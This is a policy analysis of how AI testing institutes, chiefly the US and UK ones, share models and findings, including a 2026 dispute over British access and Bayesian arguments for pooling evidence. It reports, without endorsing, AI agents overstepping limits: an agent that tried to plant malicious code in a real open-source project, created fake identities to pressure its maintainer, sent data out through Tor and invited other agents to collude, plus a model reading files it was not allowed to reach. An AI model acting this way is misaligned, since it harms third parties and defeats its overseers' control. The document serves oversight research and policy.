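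The agenda in San Francisco was less sensitive. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed three priorities for the meeting with allies: synthetic content (such as faked images), testing general-purpose models, and risk assessment. On the same day, it announced a separate group to plan weapons-related tests, the TRAINS taskforce, whose members all came from American agencies.

### The joint testing exercises

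The Network has published three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download from Meta. They used three public tests, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The Network chose easy tests because it wanted to learn how institutes could test a model together.

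The mathematics results show why partners need more than a score. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the Network reports that the American testers measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, although all three had tested the same model on the same questions. They then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

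On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 with the American testers, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. The scores differed because the American testers had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

Testers who can disagree by six percentage points on a test of school mathematics can also disagree on a test about biological weapons. But the logs of a weapons test would contain the questions and the model's answers, which may be classified. The institutes might therefore be unable to compare logs, which is how they settled the disagreement in the pilot.

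A second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. The published results don't show which model was which.

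The institutes also compared an AI grader with human graders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. An institute that accepts a partner's automated scores without reading any of the responses could be badly misled.

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one unnamed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and another in about 23%. AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

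UK AISI led the cyber part. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two unnamed open models 119 public hacking challenges and varied the settings to see what affected the scores. Removing individual tools or changing the instructions made no significant difference. Making the output more random clearly lowered one model's score but not the other's.

This part was the closest any of the Network's published exercises came to measuring a dangerous capability. But it would not have helped an ally judge a particular model, because the report doesn't name the models. The United States did not take part in the exercise, although for one set of challenges the testers used an American version published by CAISI.

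None of the three exercises tested biological, chemical or nuclear risk. The institutes used downloadable models and mostly public tests, so they needed neither security clearances nor a developer's permission. These two requirements are the main obstacles to sharing a finding about an unreleased American model, so the exercises gave the members little practice in overcoming them.

The members also had very different amounts of practice in running tests. Adan and colleagues recorded from the reports what each institute did. Singapore and Britain helped to lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. The reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, so Canada and Kenya may have run models without it being recorded. Still, the record suggests that some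 members would find it hard to repeat a dangerous-capability test even if a partner gave them everything they needed.

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026. Smaller groups have continued to test together. Singapore and South Korea followed up the agent exercise with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

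### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed the Network's new name, which dropped the word "safety". Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The joint exercises had always been about measurement, so the new name described the Network's published work better than the old one.

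The American government gave its own reasons for staying. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". None of these aims requires the United States to tell its partners what American models can do.

In February 2026 the members published their shared view that testers should set clear objectives, make their methods repeatable, state how uncertain their results are and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. They did not agree on what information testers should share, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. The question concerned testers in general,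 including private ones, but 15 months after promising to share "as appropriate", the members had not publicly defined what was appropriate.

The Network's first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July and is for outside testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. Much of its advice would have prevented the trouble in the pilot. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five for early experiments, most of the rest for improving the elicitation, and typically 20–30% of the total for the final score. It also recommends recording whether safeguards were on and keeping full logs, because summary statistics alone aren't enough.

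The guidance does not cover jailbreak testing, agent testing, assessments that need specialist knowledge, or human uplift trials. It also leaves out how to write a new test and how to interpret the results. These exclusions cover most of UK AISI's and CAISI's work on measuring dangerous capabilities, including the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

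Canada's institute went further in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The institute would withhold weapons-related questions from the public but explain how the testers wrote and checked them, perhaps with invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the questions themselves. Testers could also send details of jailbreaks securely to trusted parties, and the post names the Network's members as an example. This is the clearest public argument by a member institute for sharing sensitive evidence with the other members, but it is not the Network's policy.

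### What Britain and the United States share bilaterally

The US and UK, which have the most advanced testing institutes, have published more sensitive work together. In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the models' release. The institutes ran separate tests and published joint reports in November and December. Both reports covered biology, cyber abilities, and software and AI development, and the one on Claude also covered safeguards. Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved 45%.

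The reports named the models, gave scores and explained the general methods, which the Network has not done for any unreleased model. They left out the contents of Britain's private cyber challenges and had no section on chemical or nuclear weapons. The published biology scores came from research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences, and did not directly measure how much the models could help someone make a weapon. A reader can't tell whether the institutes also ran more sensitive biology tests and kept those results private. The institutes did not say whether either model was safe to release.

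The two institutes have not published a joint report of this kind on an American model since. They have worked with OpenAI on its safeguards, and they co-wrote a paper on how to analyse the logs of AI tests, which the Network's guidance recommends. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

The Kimi K3 assessment is good evidence that the two institutes could still reach a joint judgement about cyber risk six weeks after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. It also compares Kimi K3 with leading American models, so at least one institute contributed results on American models to a document that both approved. But Kimi K3's Chinese developer was about to release it for download, so the assessment shows little about what either institute would share about an unreleased model from an American company.

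The table places each exchange at the most sensitive level that the public record supports.

| Exchange | Participants | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Results on harmless tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | US and UK | Results on dangerous capabilities |
| Language exercise, February 2025 | Nine members, with some American input | Results on harmless tasks |
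| Agent exercise, July 2025 | All members except the US | Results on harmless tasks |
| Data leakage by agents, 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Results on harmless tasks |
| Consensus document, February 2026 | All ten members | Methods |
| Best-practice document, July 2026 | All ten members | Methods |
| Paper on analysing logs | US and UK | Methods |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | US and UK | Results on dangerous capabilities |

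No exchange clearly included the underlying evidence. The closest case is the language exercise, which also had a cyber part. Adan and colleagues report that France contributed an internal cyber test to the exercise. If the test was still private, France gave its partners material that an institute would normally protect, although nothing suggests that this test was especially dangerous.

### Thurnherr's framework

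Lara Thurnherr of King's College London has made the most systematic attempt to define "as appropriate". She began the work in 2024, before both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and asked what they should share with the whole Network.

Thurnherr gives three reasons for sharing. Sharing helps governments agree on the risks, which spares companies conflicting demands and makes it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest standards. It builds trust, because other countries depend on the two governments closest to the leading developers. It also builds capacity, since partners who receive tools and early research don't have to repeat the work.

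Thurnherr's main arguments against sharing are that it could lose developers' trust and lead to leaks. A company that sees an institute share its secrets may stop providing them and become less willing to help with standards. A leak could help a rival government catch up or a criminal misuse a model. She also mentions smaller drawbacks, such as the staff time required and the risk that everyone adopts the same methods. The pilot supports this last worry, because the testers discovered the problems with their software only by running the same test separately.

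For information that would be useful to share, she asks two questions. Is it commercially sensitive or proprietary? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI, or increase risks to national security? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, they should not give it to the Network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

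Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, is an easy case for sharing because it contains no company secrets and would give an attacker very little help. Thurnherr calls this category "no brainers". It also includes definitions of AI incidents, testing standards and lessons about how to set up an institute.

Thurnherr places detailed test methods, including the tasks and elicitation techniques, in a "gray area". A method may or may not reveal something about a developer's model. Sharing it would let more institutes run the test, but a leak could help criminals draw out the same abilities. This category is probably too broad. Leaking an effective jailbreak or a scaffold that improves hacking would plainly help criminals, which would rule out sharing it with the Network, but leaking a method of grading mathematics would not help them. Thurnherr acknowledges that future work should divide her categories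 more finely.

Test results for an unreleased model are "high trust" information. Competitors could learn from them what a company is about to launch, and foreign governments could learn which research is worth copying. Thurnherr would therefore withhold the results from the Network until the model's release, when they move into the grey area. This protects the company, but most allies would learn of a dangerous ability only once the public could use it, when they would have lost the chance to prepare.

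The framework's biggest weakness is that it doesn't account for how useful the information would be. The two questions apply only when sharing would be beneficial, but beyond that, the framework treats a finding that could prevent an attack the same as one that is merely interesting. That may be reasonable for routine exchanges, where the benefits are modest and the loss of a relationship with a company could last for years. In an emergency, it could lead an institute to withhold the finding its allies most need. Thurnherr does leave some room for exceptions, because she treats the high-trust category as a default and suggests that institutes could share less detailed versions of some sensitive reports.

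### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's recommendations

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* by Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024). The paper's list of low-risk information is almost the same as Thurnherr's, but they adapted it from a draft of her paper, so it isn't independent support.

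They were somewhat keener on sharing results, and thought institutes should probably share some safety findings so that members without access to a model would still understand the risks. But they saw the same difficulty with developers, who might refuse to sign voluntary testing agreements if they expected an institute to pass on the results. They also expected governments to hold back results related to national security, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

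Adan, Guest and Araujo would decide whether to share methods of testing national security risks mainly by who would receive them. They suggest that such methods might best stay among institutes that have the right security infrastructure and whose governments already share intelligence. This is more practical than a single rule for ten members, since Britain and the United States already have ways of handling each other's secrets. But it would probably exclude Kenya, and might exclude the EU AI Office, despite the office's legal power over developers. Canada later suggested that jailbreak details could go to members of the Network, which is a considerably more generous approach.

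They also proposed a formal structure for the Network. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with full access to shared resources and strong cybersecurity, while others would be associates or observers. A secretariat would run the Network, and members would exchange technical details through secure protocols, much as national financial intelligence units share information about money laundering. The Network now has a coordinator, but it has not announced a secure channel or different levels of access. Without them, a member with a sensitive finding must either tell everyone or make a private arrangement.

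### What the public record cannot show

Institutes publish guidance and harmless results, but they have good reason not to announce that they have exchanged a classified finding about a pathogen. The public record therefore makes their cooperation look more harmless than it is, and the difference could be small or large.

The absence of public evidence of secret exchanges is probably more informative about the whole Network than about Britain and the United States, its two most closely allied members, because many more people would know about an exchange among all ten members. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Britain and the United States regularly exchange secret findings about AI and biological weapons, and that such an exchange would have a 10% chance of becoming public. Finding no trace of it should lower the estimate only to about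 47%. If an exchange among all ten members would have a 50% chance of becoming public, finding no trace should lower the same starting estimate to about 33%.

Even proof of a secret exchange would not show who received the findings or how detailed they were. British and American intelligence agencies have their own channels, so a finding about a model's hacking ability could reach GCHQ without reaching the testers at UK AISI. The British could also receive either a one-line warning or a complete set of logs, and only the logs would let the testers find the kind of mistake the pilot uncovered.

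## Withholding a model from an ally: the 2026 dispute over British testing

American, British and Singaporean testers disagreed about a model's mathematics scores, and they could work out the reason because all three teams had the model. If only the Americans had run it, 96.4% would have been the only figure, and nobody would have had much reason to doubt it. Withholding a model from an ally therefore goes further than withholding a finding. An ally denied only a finding can still run its own test, but without the model it can't produce its own evidence or check its partner's.

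| | The ally receives its partner's finding | The ally doesn't receive it |
|---|---|---|
| **The ally has the model** | It can repeat the test and compare results | It can run its own test, but doesn't know what its partner found |
| **The ally doesn't have the model** | It has to trust its partner's result | It knows only what is public |

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second test can help. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two institutes test the model independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Institutes use similar methods, so their mistakes probably overlap. If the British would miss half of whatever the Americans miss, the chance that both miss it is 15%. If Britain only receives the American result, the chance of missing it stays at 30%, even if the Americans share that result in full.

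In September 2026, Britain was in the bottom row of the table for at least one leading American model.

### Access before September

The UK AI Security Institute's April test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what an ally can add when it has the model. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a simulation involving industrial control technology, but the testers explained that it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. An official who saw only the score might have been reassured, even though the result revealed little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

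The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only foreign government body to receive Mythos Preview for testing, and no public source contradicts this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company extended Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos models to secure their software, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Some of these organisations may be government agencies, but an agency that uses a model to find flaws in its own software has not necessarily measured what the model could do for an attacker.

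In June, a short-lived US Commerce Department order required Anthropic to suspend access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The company described the order publicly and an unnamed American official confirmed it, so there is little doubt about what happened.

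British testers had already examined both models by then. Anthropic said, according to Quartz, that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) could not establish what the company had done to satisfy the government. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide, but it restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations while it discussed other partners with the government.

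As worded, the June order would have covered British testers, but it is unclear whether they kept any access while it was in force. They had access to Mythos 5 by late July, when it misbehaved in one of their tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations.

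In June, two White House offices similarly asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One of them was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also made the September request. UK AISI was testing a version of GPT-5.6 by the end of July, so the administration's summer restrictions on who could use the most capable models did not shut British testers out for long.

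People outside the administration could not easily tell who would get access next. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cited two anonymous sources who said the government was approving companies' lists of partners. The White House said taking part was voluntary. By September, companies were keen to join the government's "trusted partner" programme, but outsiders understood little about it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

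### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The company's announcement, which Stan quoted, said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

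Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. So it is well established that Anthropic withheld the model, but not why it did. Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review leading AI models in future.

Some outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, says that an external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Without the model, British testers could not check that rating or measure how often the same thing would happen in their own tests.

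On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) connected the request with these launches in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and wrote that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

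The evidence for the request comes from anonymous officials. A senior American official explained it to Politico, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Officials of two governments are unlikely to confirm the same false story to different outlets, so the request very probably happened. Anthropic gave Politico no comment, OpenAI gave Bloomberg none, and the White House answered neither outlet, as Stan reported. Neither company answered Kelly before publication.

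The stated reason is less well supported because it comes only from the American official. The official said the United States wanted to review new models first, to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked to justify this, the official said it was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the same explanation, but it was repeating the report and so isn't a second source.

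The claim that the policy covered every new model is hard to assess. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its launch in June, which seems to contradict the claim, but American agencies might have started testing it even earlier. Perhaps they had always tested models first, and the change in September was that the British had to wait until after the launch.

Some British work on new American models continued after the White House's request. UK AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. The institute may have received the model before the request, or tested it only after its release.

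### The reversal

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Butcher's summary of that report, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), said that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times reported that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treated the access as restored.

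The usual figure of 17 days measures the time between two newspaper reports. The White House could have made the request well before 24 September, and Mythos 5.1 launched 40 days before the reported reversal. Butcher wrote that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Reuters called it a request. Butcher also wrote that the order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but dated it to September, which would leave almost no time for it to affect a launch on 1 September. Anthropic's announcement shows that the company was coordinating access with the government, but not who first proposed leaving the British out.

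It is also unclear whether UK AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1. In mid-November, its list of publications included no evaluation of the model, but the institute keeps much of its work private and could have run a test without announcing it. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which makes a late test of Mythos 5.1 less useful.

### Reasons to test at home first

The American government's best reason for testing first is that it has systems to protect. Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, and engineers need time to fix such weaknesses before many people can use a similar tool. British testers could not do this work for the Americans. UK AISI argued in October 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests, and each government knows most about its own networks.

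This is a good argument for an American test before a model's general release, but a weaker one for keeping the model from British testers in the meantime. If both governments tested during the same weeks, American engineers could finish their repairs just as quickly. Making the British wait protects American systems only if British access adds a risk, for example because a tester might misuse the model or a hostile government might hack the institute.

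Limiting how many people can use a dangerous model does reduce that kind of risk, and UK AISI's access is unusually sensitive because developers switch off safeguards for it. But the whole institute had only about 100 employees in May. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which would mean 1,500 new users if each organisation gave the model to just ten people. The group that received Mythos 5.1 was probably smaller, but it is hard to see why a small British testing team would have been among the riskiest users.

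Testers usually access a model remotely, so a thief would have to steal it from the developer rather than from them. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, the main theft risk is at the companies, and excluding British testers does very little to reduce it.

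The official's remark about American companies suggests another motive, to control a national asset. On this view, the United States is entitled to decide who receives technology its companies developed, particularly if it has military uses. A government that controls access can also use it to bargain. Britain and the United States disagree about AI regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. There is no public evidence that the White House used testing as leverage in this dispute. The argument for control is coherent, but it is about American power, and someone could accept it without believing that withholding models makes either country safer.

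### How safely an ally can handle a model

A government that lends an ally a dangerous model needs to trust the ally's precautions. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed a serious failure of its own precautions. The official who explained the White House request to Politico gave a different reason, so the incident is relevant only as evidence of how well the institute safeguards models.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but a human maintainer refused.

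The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It found that no real-world harm had resulted, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant. One agent had also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents access to the open internet to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve as intended, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the necessary instructions. The institute said it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran.

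The institute responded by building finer controls on internet access into its cyber simulations, so that testers must justify access instead of allowing it by default. It also began introducing real-time monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and extra checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. It planned an independent review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, and on 1 October published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Anthropic also tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek.

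This was a failure of custody, and an American official could reasonably ask for proof of the new controls before approving British access to a stronger model. But the agents used an internet connection that the testers had given them, and did not escape from the test environment or attack the institute's other systems. The obvious remedy is a condition on how the British run their tests, such as a ban on open internet access without real-time monitoring.

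American testers need the same precautions. Butcher also cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude, during testing, tried to submit a tip to the police about an unsolved murder without any real information about the case. A rule that disqualified testers for a single failure would make it hard for the developers themselves to qualify.

### What Britain and the United States lose

Because Mythos 5.1 was withheld from British testers, the public has only Anthropic's own figure for how often the model misbehaves. According to eWeek, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about 30% of its simulations, while Mythos 5 had done so in roughly 80%. Anthropic warned against treating these figures as a forecast of what the model would do in real use. British testers had watched Mythos 5 misbehave on the live internet and would have been well placed to check whether its successor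 was safer. They were able to make this comparison for OpenAI's models. The evaluation that UK AISI published on 28 September found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same type more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The United States also loses out when a model is withheld from British testers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing leading models before release. When developers fix these in time, they protect American users as well as British ones. The American centre, with perhaps a third of the British staff, can't easily replace this work.

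A delay matters even if the ally eventually gets the model. If British testing started only after the full 30 days of early American access that Trump's June order allows, the wait would take up about a third of the roughly twelve weeks between the launches of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. By the time British testers finished a thorough evaluation, the developer might be close to replacing the model.

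Britain faces much the same risks from the model as everyone else. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards that block or limit Fable's performance in dangerous areas. Anthropic opened the earlier Fable 5 to users worldwide the day after the June controls ended. If criminals find a way past Fable's safeguards, they can use the model against British hospitals whether or not British testers have examined it. British testers can buy access to a public model, but only with its safeguards on.

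Restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations affected defence as well as testing. Those organisations could use a stronger model to find and fix flaws in their software, while most of their British counterparts had to wait. The policy of securing American systems first therefore delayed protection for allied systems, even if many of them ran the same software.

The episode showed how little Britain can rely on existing agreements. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included sharing access to models, according to UK AISI's summary of it. But the agreement did not bind the White House two years later, and Britain has no law that could compel an American company to cooperate. The reported reversal let companies share their models with Britain without defying the administration, but it did not oblige them to. UK AISI still needs a willing developer and a White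 House that doesn't object.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't assume it will keep its privileged access. They recommend expanding work that depends less on it, such as supporting British companies that test AI systems and researching how to verify what AI agents do. Such work would make the institute more resilient, but it wouldn't give Britain evidence about an unreleased American model. Britain can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission and use the results to estimate what the best closed models had been able to do months before.

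A narrower American rule would avoid most of these problems. American and British testers could start on the same day, with the British agreeing to network restrictions and monitoring that the Americans could inspect. If American officials needed exclusive access to fix a particular weakness, they could ask for a set number of days and tell the British when it would end. The United States would still control which foreign organisations received the model for ordinary use. British ministers would know when to expect their own evidence, and could decide whether they needed to act on the American result before then.

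## Joint assessment when partners hold different information

If British ministers had to act before their own testers had finished, they would be relying on a result they couldn't check. They could accept the American judgement or delay the decision until they had their own. The two governments could also make a joint assessment, combining their evidence to reach a single judgement of the threat that both then act on.

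Outsiders may struggle to tell these arrangements apart, because any of them can end in a joint statement. When one partner adopts another's judgement, it also adopts any mistakes, and only one body of evidence supports the statement, however many governments sign. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. A government that had adopted the earlier rating would have shared the error until Anthropic corrected it.

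With parallel national judgements, each government uses its own evidence and the partners compare conclusions afterwards. The British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were close to this, since the institutes tested separately and published their results together. Their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was more of a joint product, but it did not commit either government to any action.

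In a joint assessment, the partners reason from everything any of them knows. Basic probability theory shows how much this can change their conclusion.

### How a test result should change an estimate

Suppose several governments want to know whether a new model gives novices serious uplift with a biological weapon. Before anyone tests it, they put the chance at 10%. If that estimate is right, 100 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous and 900 are harmless. A test gives an alarming result for 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, which is 80 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones. About 31% of the 260 models with alarming results are therefore dangerous, so a government that sees an alarming result should raise its estimate from 10% to about 31%.

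This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 out of 13, again 31%.

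The figure is this low, even though the test is right 80% of the time, because harmless models outnumber the others nine to one in the example and so produce most of the alarms. Both the 10% and the ratio of 4 are invented. They would be hard to establish for a real test, because testers would need to know how often it raises an alarm about models that turn out to be harmless.

### Scattered evidence

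Suppose that American, British and Japanese testers each run a test like this and each get an alarming result. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one team doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Each government will restrict the model if it thinks the danger is at least 50% likely. If they keep their results to themselves, each government puts the probability at 31% and none of them acts. If they pool their results, each of the three results multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability above the threshold, and all three governments should act.

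| Alarming results a government knows about | Odds | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Exchanging conclusions instead of evidence doesn't necessarily help. If three partners each report a 31% probability that a model is unsafe, they seem to agree that it is probably safe, and averaging their estimates gives 31% again. To combine the estimates correctly, the partners need to know that everyone started from 10% and that their test results are independent. They could tell one another both without revealing any test questions.

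Governments could also try to compensate by acting on weaker evidence. The next table shows what would happen to the 1,000 imaginary models if all three partners tested every one. In the separate cases, a model counts as restricted if at least one partner acts. In the pooled cases, the partners also share their reassuring results, each of which divides the odds by four.

| Arrangement | Threshold for acting | Dangerous models restricted (of 100) | Harmless models restricted (of 900) |
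|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Separate | 30% | 99 | 439 |
| Pooled | 50% | 51 | 7 |
| Pooled | 30% | 90 | 94 |

A government that fears a pandemic may well prefer the lower threshold, since the higher one misses about half of the dangerous models even with pooling. But without pooling, the lower threshold leads to restrictions on nearly half of the harmless models. Developers would soon stop cooperating with institutes that imposed such restrictions, particularly where testing is voluntary.

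Pooling also makes initial disagreements matter less. Suppose Britain starts from 20% and the United States from 5%. After one alarming result, Britain is at 50% and the United States at 17%, so they would probably disagree about what to do. After all three results, they are at 94% and 77%, and both would act.

Three tests of the same ability are the simplest case. Partners often hold different kinds of evidence that mean little separately. An American agency might know that a particular group keeps failing at one step in making a nerve agent, while British testers know that a model is unusually good at explaining that step. These facts are much more worrying together than separately. Developers hold relevant evidence too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen concerning results in biological uplift trials and had blocked potential attempts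 to misuse its models for biological weapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A joint assessment by governments alone could miss such evidence.

### Double counting

Partners can also make the opposite mistake and count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose only the Americans have tested the model. They pass their alarming result to Australia and Canada, each of which warns Britain but, because of originator control, cannot say where its information came from. A British official sees warnings from two reliable allies, multiplies the odds by four for each, and reaches 64%. The correct figure is 31%, because there was only one test. Britain would then restrict the model on evidence that doesn't meet its own threshold.

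A careful official would suspect that both warnings come from the same test, and can allow for that possibility. Suppose its chance is 50%. If the model is dangerous, the chance of two alarming reports is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. The ratio is 6, instead of 16 for independent tests, and the estimate rises to 40%, still too low to justify action. With these numbers, two warnings justify action only if the chance of a common source is below about 22%. An alliance in which one or two members do most of the testing would rarely meet that condition.

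If Britain then tells the Americans that it now puts the danger at 64%, they may also make the error of treating this estimate, which is partly based on their own test, as independent support for that test. To prevent these errors, the British official needs to know only whether the two warnings depend on the same test, not who ran it.

### Silence

Governments also draw conclusions when a partner tells them nothing. How much they should infer depends on how reliably the partner would have reported bad news.

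Suppose a partner has run the same test, which gives an alarming result with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is harmless, and passes on 90% of its alarming results. The chance of hearing nothing alarming is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 if the model is dangerous, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 if it is harmless. Silence should therefore lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. If the partner passes on only 30% of its alarming results, the two chances are 0.76 and 0.94, and silence should lower the estimate only to about 8%. An official who assumes the higher reporting rate when the lower one is correct will underestimate the probability of danger by more than half.

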